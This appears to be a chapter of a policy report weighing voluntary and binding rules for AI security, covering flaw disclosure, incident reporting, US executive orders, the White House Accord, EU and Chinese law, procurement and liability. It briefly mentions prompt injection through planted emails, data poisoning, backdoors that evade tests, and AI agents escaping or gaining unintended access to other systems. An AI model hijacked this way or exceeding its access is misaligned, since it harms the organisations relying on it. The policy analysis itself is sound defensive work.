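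The number of software flaws is already a challenge. Google's threat researchers found that vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026 (IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*). In October, Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them. He also said most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" because attackers cannot reach or exploit them in practice (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*).

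Sorting flaws may therefore be Gold Eagle's most useful function. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Flaws in models also need sorting, but by different criteria. Gazlay wants proof that attackers can exploit a flaw before he tells anyone to act. For the scheduling attack, that proof would be how often the attack succeeds and a list of the assistant's permissions.

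### Proposals for reporting incidents

On 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage organisations to report incidents. CNA reports that Emil Michael, its vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also considered how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The officials announced no new rules.

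A reporting rule for critical infrastructure is closer to completion. Under a 2022 law, larger companies in 16 sectors, including energy, finance and healthcare, would have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reports that the final rule was under White House review by 1 October and would probably take effect in early 2027. The rule would probably cover a hijacked agent that seriously disrupted a power company, but it would not cover the scheduling flaw before anyone had exploited it, because the duty to report begins only when an incident occurs.

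House Republicans introduced a bill in November to create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would investigate major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them, but could not regulate companies. A majority of the board would have to approve each investigation. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of the board's findings, which might make witnesses more candid. The board could give the public an account of an AI failure that did not come only from the company responsible, but that account might arrive long after other companies needed the warning.

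### Was the 2015 sharing law renewed?

Congress has renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 only for short periods. The law, which is separate from the agency CISA, protects companies from certain lawsuits when they monitor their systems and share information about threats. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the law also protects companies from antitrust claims and exempts the shared information from public-records requests.

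CISA 2015 first lapsed at the end of September 2025. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. After it lapsed again, President Trump signed an extension on 3 February. The extension ran until 30 September and applied retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A temporary funding law then extended CISA 2015 to 11 December.

MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate has not agreed. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

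Disputes over the war with Iran have also delayed the defence bill, and some lawmakers fear it could fail for the first time in decades (Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026)). On 3 December the Senate majority leader began the process for a vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill, but negotiators had not yet released the text (Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026)). According to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, another temporary funding measure seems inevitable. Congress could use it to extend the sharing law again.

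Business groups told House leaders in July that another lapse would put Gold Eagle at risk, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The groups have an interest in keeping their members' legal protections, but their argument is plausible. A company's lawyers may hesitate to approve sharing if the protection could disappear within weeks, even if Congress later restores it retroactively. Comparing how much companies shared before and during the two lapses would help test the claim.

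### When to publish a flaw that has no fix

Publishing a flaw lets owners protect themselves and lets the public judge the vendor, but it also shows attackers what to try. For ordinary software, a vendor can reduce this conflict by releasing a fix at the same time, although a flaw in a model may have no fix.

A simple calculation helps show what the decision depends on. Suppose 1,000 organisations use the scheduling assistant, and attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding the flaw on their own. If everyone keeps it secret for six months, the chance that attackers find it is:

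1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

On average, secrecy therefore leaves about 470 organisations exposed to attackers who know about the flaw. Publication tells attackers at once but exposes only the organisations that don't protect themselves, so it is the better choice if more than 53% of organisations do. Most might quickly install an automatic patch, but if the only protection is to switch off a function they rely on, perhaps 20% would act, and publication would leave 800 exposed.

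Comiter argued that attackers usually already know about flaws in AI systems. When they do, the 47% rises towards 100% and publication does little harm. His argument is strong for general methods, such as hiding instructions in an email, but weaker for a specific sentence that works against a well-defended model, because a skilled person may have spent weeks finding it.

The calculation treats every exposed organisation alike, although a hospital may have more to lose than a bookshop. It also leaves out an advantage of publishing a flaw, which is that people can then look for signs that someone has already used it.

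A compromise is to give the exact attack only to those who need it. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, sharing it with 12 developers carries a leak risk of about 1.2%, compared with about 63% for sharing it with all 1,000 customers. Developers need the exact wording to test their own models, since attacks that beat the strongest model in Gray Swan's contest often worked on the others too. Customers mostly need to know which product has the flaw, what an attacker could do and which permission to withdraw.

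If outsiders don't know the details of an attack, they can't check whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. A coordinator such as CERT could keep the details private and arrange for an independent tester to repeat the test. The vendor could then publish the attack's success rate before and after its changes, which would give customers more information than a claim that it had "addressed" the problem.

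Participants in the 2022 workshop disagreed about how much to disclose. Many opposed announcing every vulnerability to the public, but participants widely supported telling people when a high-risk AI system affects them. Many also wanted designers to disclose important trade-offs, such as those between security and performance. Neither disclosure would require publishing a working attack.

Secrecy is harder to justify after an attack, because at least one attacker already knows the method and other potential victims need a warning. A company may still need a few days to fix the flaw before it tells the public. The 72-hour rule for infrastructure allows for this by requiring a prompt report to CISA rather than immediate publication. In 2026, some AI companies disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, but they could have given the government a similar early warning. To help others,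 the government would have to pass the warning on quickly, without the details that would let someone repeat the attack.

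## Should AI security be voluntary or required by law?

The case for legal requirements is strongest for basic measures that an outsider can check, such as limits on who can copy a model's weights or which tools an agent can use. The case is weakest for requiring models to withstand attack, because nobody knows how to build a model that always can. The United States relies mainly on voluntary agreements at the federal level. The European Union has passed binding rules but has delayed some of the most relevant ones until December 2027 or later.

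### The case for compulsion

Suppose a company that runs AI models for other businesses could spend $100,000 a year to cut its yearly risk of a breach from 10% to 4%. A breach would cost the company $1 million. It would cost its customers, and the people whose details they hold, another $4 million. The company's own expected saving is:

0.06 × $1 million = $60,000

The expected saving for everyone together is:

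0.06 × $5 million = $300,000

The measure is worth three times its price, but the company would lose $40,000 a year by paying for it. A penalty could change that if it cost a careless company more than $40,000 a year on average. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $400,000.

Customers will not pay extra for security they cannot see, even though they could insist on the measure. Attackers also look for the weakest supplier. If ten resellers handle the same bank's prompts and nine protect them well, a thief can go to the tenth. A voluntary scheme is likely to attract the nine careful resellers and miss the one that most needs it. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist US think tank Third Way, objects that AI developers can also leave such a scheme at any time. It proposes mandatory vetting of frontier models, the most capable ones, and would bar the public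 release of any that fail.

### The case against, and the replies

The calculation assumes that the required measure works. If the law demanded a control that cost the same $100,000 but cut the risk only from 10% to 9.5%, it would reduce total expected losses by $25,000, which is $75,000 less than it cost. Lawmakers could easily make this mistake with AI, since attackers who adapt have beaten defences that once stopped every test attack. Rescorla warns that it is difficult to tell effective policies from ineffective or even harmful ones. A company can also satisfy a bad rule by running an easy test every year and filing the results.

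Supporters of regulation can reply that much of the necessary security work is well established and changes slowly. Stolen keys and insecure servers caused most of the known thefts from AI systems, and a duty to replace exposed passwords will still be relevant when the next model is released. Opponents could accept this and still see no need for a special AI law, because privacy and consumer laws already punish some careless handling of data.

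Small companies would find compliance hardest. A $100,000 cost that a large developer would hardly notice could use up much of a start-up's budget. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That would spare start-ups, and it makes sense for dangers from the newest models. It would do less for the AI supply chain, where a small gateway or inference provider may hold the keys of hundreds of organisations. For those companies, a threshold based on how many customers depend on them would reflect the harm to outsiders better than one based on size.

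Regulation could also delay useful defences, because a model that finds software flaws can help owners repair them. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the White House cut a planned government review of new models from 90 days to 30. Former White House adviser David Sacks called the change a "game changer" that would let developers comply without delaying releases. The risk of delay is a good argument against slow approval before release, but a weak one against requirements to guard model weights or limit an agent's permissions, which need not hold up a product for long. Some agencies hesitate to adopt AI agents because of security concerns, so credible rules might speed up adoption.

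Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the law would require. A rule requiring a record of every action an agent takes is easy to check and unlikely to become outdated, but requiring agents to resist prompt injection would either ban useful agents or force inspectors to decide how much resistance is enough.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review that works as follows:

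1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
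4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that organisations such as infrastructure operators can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

Steps 3 and 4 are voluntary for the developer. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

The order is mainly concerned with AI that attacks software, rather than with flaws in AI itself. A model that is excellent at breaking into computers could qualify for review even if nobody could hijack it, while an office agent that obeys every instruction planted in its email would not qualify if it cannot hack. The order does address some aspects of AI security, calling for the protection of American intellectual property from theft and for safeguards on models while the government has access to them. A presidential memorandum signed three days later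 goes further, directing defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short. The order also provides no new money, and storing sensitive details about models on federal computers could give attackers a new target. Even with full participation, the review could miss a backdoor, because backdoors don't affect ordinary tests of a model's abilities.

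### Is the voluntary review really voluntary?

Some critics think the government has already made the review compulsory in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. In July, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing.

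According to the article, the export controls contradict the order. The legal conflict is less clear, because the clause only prevents agencies from treating this part of the order as a source of licensing power and does not remove their powers under export law. The argument about pressure is stronger, since a developer deciding whether to volunteer has good reason to consider what happened to Anthropic.

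Secrecy makes the pressure harder to judge. The administration completed its framework for the reviews in August, but an official would not describe its contents to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Conner also wrote the article on licensing, so the two pieces are not independent criticism.

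Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups on both the left and right want the government to publish the AI review framework. Large companies had seen it, but most developers of open-source models had not. A start-up cannot prepare for a review whose rules only its larger competitors have read. The government has a fair reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train their models to pass, but this does not justify hiding the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners or a company's right to appeal.

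Officials also gain influence by choosing partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. A law could reduce this danger by setting criteria and letting courts review decisions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's role and put CAISI in charge of evaluations. But Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little for reliable, systematic assessment.

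Critics who find the review too weak and those who find it too coercive can therefore both support a public process set by Congress. They would still disagree about whether a failed review should block a release. A law blocking such releases might face a constitutional challenge, because US courts could treat publishing model code as protected speech in some cases.

### What enforces the White House Accord

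On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole arrangement.

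The accord deals more directly than the executive order with the risk that AI models will hack or gain unintended access to other systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Companies promise controls to prevent this, but the accord lets them decide how to test those controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method.

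Trump called the "super intelligence" accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. This matters because researchers and criminals have already attacked Microsoft's Copilot and accounts on Amazon's Bedrock.

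In December, the administration and the signatories agreed on some dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their controls and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian news report, adds that the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

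These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. They can learn much less about what the auditor finds, because the reports go to the company's own board. A company that advertised its compliance but ignored the accord might still face a case from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Investors and large customers could also demand the audit results.

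Voluntary cooperation also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that regular meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. A statute could specify what the companies may agree on. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include risk management and independent evaluation. The accord says only that turning its measures into law may make sense "over time".

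### Europe's binding rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest legal requirement aimed at flaws in AI systems. It requires "high-risk" systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their developers must, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure.

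The words "where appropriate" let the law adapt to new attacks but leave companies unsure what measures are enough. Technical standards were meant to fill in the details, but they were late, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties from August 2026. Under an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported. No authority can yet have enforced Article 15, so it offers no evidence about whether binding rules make AI systems safer.

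When the duties begin, developers will assess most of the listed systems themselves. Outside bodies will check some biometric systems and many regulated products. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small companies. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European intelligence service could therefore rely on a chatbot like the one in the Chinese ship case without having to meet Article 15.

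Separate duties cover the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test it against attacks and adequately protect both the model and the physical equipment it runs on. This protection requirement is the part of the Act most relevant to stolen weights. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained power to enforce them only in August 2026, and four months is too short to judge the effect of that power.

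A voluntary code of practice gives these developers one way to show that they comply, so voluntary and binding rules can work together. The law can impose the duty while industry and outside experts work out the methods, which are easier to revise than the law. The Act's separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also leave gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the Act explicitly defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models, although developers of both have reporting duties.

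The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to design products securely, supply security updates and keep a list of software components. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

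These rules suit the ordinary flaws that let researchers take over Meta Muse's machine, but they are harder to apply to the model. They require products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, based on a risk assessment. Taken literally, that could rule out almost any agent that reads email from strangers, because prompt injection is a known vulnerability without a complete fix. Regulators will probably have to accept measures that limit the damage instead. The law also leaves out many services that people use only through a website, so two similar chatbots could face different rules.

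### Chinese rules and the meaning of "security"

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to undergo a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The companies must also register their algorithms with the authorities. "Security" in these rules includes political and social content, so a chatbot could fail the assessment because of its answers about the government, even if nobody could hijack it.

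A technical document from 2024 shows how a rule can be strict and still miss an attack. It told developers to draw at least 4,000 items at random from their training data for people to inspect, and required at least 96% to be acceptable. That is a reasonable check for a dataset full of banned material. If poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the items, however, the chance of finding even one in 4,000 would be:

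1 − (1 − 0.0000016)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

China has more binding AI rules than the US federal government, but its models are not necessarily more secure. CAISI's tests found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than the US models in the comparison, although no similar federal rules covered the US models.

### Using the government's purchasing power

A government can require security from its own suppliers without regulating the whole market. The US defence authorisation law for 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors and put them into its contracts. These must address risks such as poisoned data, tampering and theft. The law also orders the Pentagon to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek and certain other companies linked to foreign adversaries.

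In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to CAISI, the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) proposes extending this approach to every federal agency. FDD says suppliers should meet updated NIST standards and give agents only the autonomy their tasks require, and agencies should test agents before use and again after significant changes. These conditions address the permissions that let a planted email cause a leak in the port authority example.

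FDD would also require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the data, models and outside components in a product. It cites an analysis of ClawHub, an online marketplace for agent skills, that found 824 harmful or unauthorised skills among about 10,700. With a list, an agency could quickly check whether it had installed any of these skills, and could also spot a model from a banned supplier. The list would not reveal 250 poisoned documents inside a web archive, because the archive would appear as one legitimate item.

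Government contracts can back security requirements with serious penalties. An agency can cancel the purchase, and a contractor who knowingly lies about meeting a requirement can owe the government three times its losses under the False Claims Act. Suppliers often sell the same product to hospitals and banks, so these customers may also benefit from security improvements made for the government. But companies that sell nothing to the government can ignore the rules, and small suppliers may stop bidding if compliance costs too much.

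Governments can also use their purchasing power for reasons that have little to do with vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Whatever the merits of that decision, buyers outside government would learn more from an exclusion if it were based on published security requirements and test results.

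### Audits and liability

US states have gone further than Congress. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to report critical safety incidents. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois also requires safety audits, and that California passed laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors.

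An independent audit should catch a company that claims to restrict access to its model weights but gives half its staff a copy. It is less useful if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own plan, because a weak plan is easy to follow. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee also has a reason to be lenient. Validating auditors could help with both problems if it includes testing whether they can find deliberately planted weaknesses.

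Under liability, a court instead makes the company pay for the harm after a failure, and the company decides how to prevent it. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay the full $5 million would save $300,000 a year by spending $100,000. No regulator would have to choose the control, which answers much of the objection to box-ticking.

Liability works only if victims can discover the breach, prove its cause and sue. If they recover a tenth of their $4 million loss, a breach costs the company $1.4 million. The measure then saves the company 0.06 × $1.4 million, or $84,000, so it still isn't worth buying. None of the three breached providers in the Dragos test had noticed the intruders, so their customers had little chance of suing over the theft. A court award also couldn't repair the damage if a foreign intelligence service had read an agency's secrets.

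The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these cases easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove the maker was negligent, and the maker cannot reduce its liability just because a hacker exploited the defect. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and personal data files. It does not compensate companies for leaked business secrets, which were among the main things at risk in the thefts from inference providers.

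*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection could attract companies that would fight a mandatory rule, and competing certifiers might update their methods faster than a legislature could.

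Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, in which case victims of a jailbroken model would lose the right to sue and get little security in return. The government could reduce this risk by withdrawing authorisation from certifiers whose clients keep failing. Ball's protection covers misuse by customers, which is different from an outsider attacking a customer's agent, so a company whose agent leaked a patrol schedule to a stranger might still be liable.

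### Limits on high-risk uses

Under Comiter's 2019 proposal for "AI security compliance", regulators would require government bodies and operators of high-risk systems to follow a programme modelled on the security rules for businesses that accept payment cards. Before adopting AI, an organisation would carry out a suitability test that weighs the benefits against how easily someone could attack the system and how much harm would follow. The organisation could then decide to use less AI, or none, because some flaws may have no adequate defence for a particular job.

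An organisation that went ahead would have to protect its data and models and prepare a response to attacks. Comiter wanted the response plan to include a map of systems that share data or models, so that a successful attack on one would alert the owners of the others. This part of the proposal still holds up because it does not depend on a perfect defence. The proposal's weakness is that the organisation that wants the system would also judge whether the system is suitable. For a power grid or a weapon, an outside body should at least review that judgement.

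FDD recommends starting in a similar way, by deciding which outcomes nobody can tolerate and then designing the system so that the agent cannot cause them. For example, a law could forbid language models from overriding the protective devices at a substation. An inspector could check compliance by examining the wiring and software permissions. The guidance from CISA and its partners already advises against letting language models make safety decisions, but operators do not have to follow it.

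Existing bans on AI uses mostly serve aims other than security. To protect people's rights, the AI Act has prohibited practices such as social scoring since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Banning a use also removes its benefits, including any safety benefit. If a model detects dangerous pressure in a pipeline sooner than an operator would, forbidding it could lead to deaths. Allowing the model to raise an alarm but not control the valves would keep most of the benefit, though an operator who trusted the model too much could still shut the pipeline down in response to a planted false alarm.

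### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Flaw addressed | Who is bound | Who checks | Penalty | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Mainly AI's ability to attack software | Developers that volunteer | NSA and other agencies | None in the order | Changed at least one release, if government pressure counts |
| White House Accord | Models that exceed their limits, among other risks | Six companies, morally | Auditors the companies hire | None | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |
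| AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoning, evasion, leaks | Developers of high-risk systems | Mostly the developers, then authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None, as duties start in December 2027 |
| AI Act, largest models | Weak testing, stolen weights | Developers of those models | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Too early to judge |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws in software and devices | Manufacturers | Mostly the manufacturers, then authorities | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Too early to judge |
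| Chinese measures | Mainly unlawful content | Providers of public services | Providers and regulators | Warnings, suspension of service | Not shown for hijacking or poisoning |
| US defence purchasing | Poisoning, tampering, theft | Contractors | Pentagon | Lost contracts, damages for fraud | No known measurement |
| State laws and audits | Poor protection of weights, weak safety plans | Mainly large developers | State officials, auditors in Illinois | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California | Too early to judge |
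| EU product liability | Defects that injure people or damage property | Makers and importers | Courts | Compensation | Starts on 9 December 2026 |
| Limits on use | Any flaw that could cause the forbidden outcome | Operators | Inspectors | Depends on the law | Strong in principle where the system has no means to act |

The binding laws have larger penalties than the voluntary schemes, but none has yet been shown to reduce attacks on AI. The closest evidence concerns older laws that require companies to tell people when a breach has exposed their data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

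This modest benefit from a fairly cheap requirement supports the view that legal duties can change how companies behave, but it does not show that a costly rule on AI testing would do as well. AI laws will also be harder to study this way, because a developer usually offers the same model in every state, so a rule in Illinois may change what people use in Texas. Researchers could instead compare companies just above and just below a law's size threshold, if both groups let the same outside team attack their systems before the law takes effect and again a year later.
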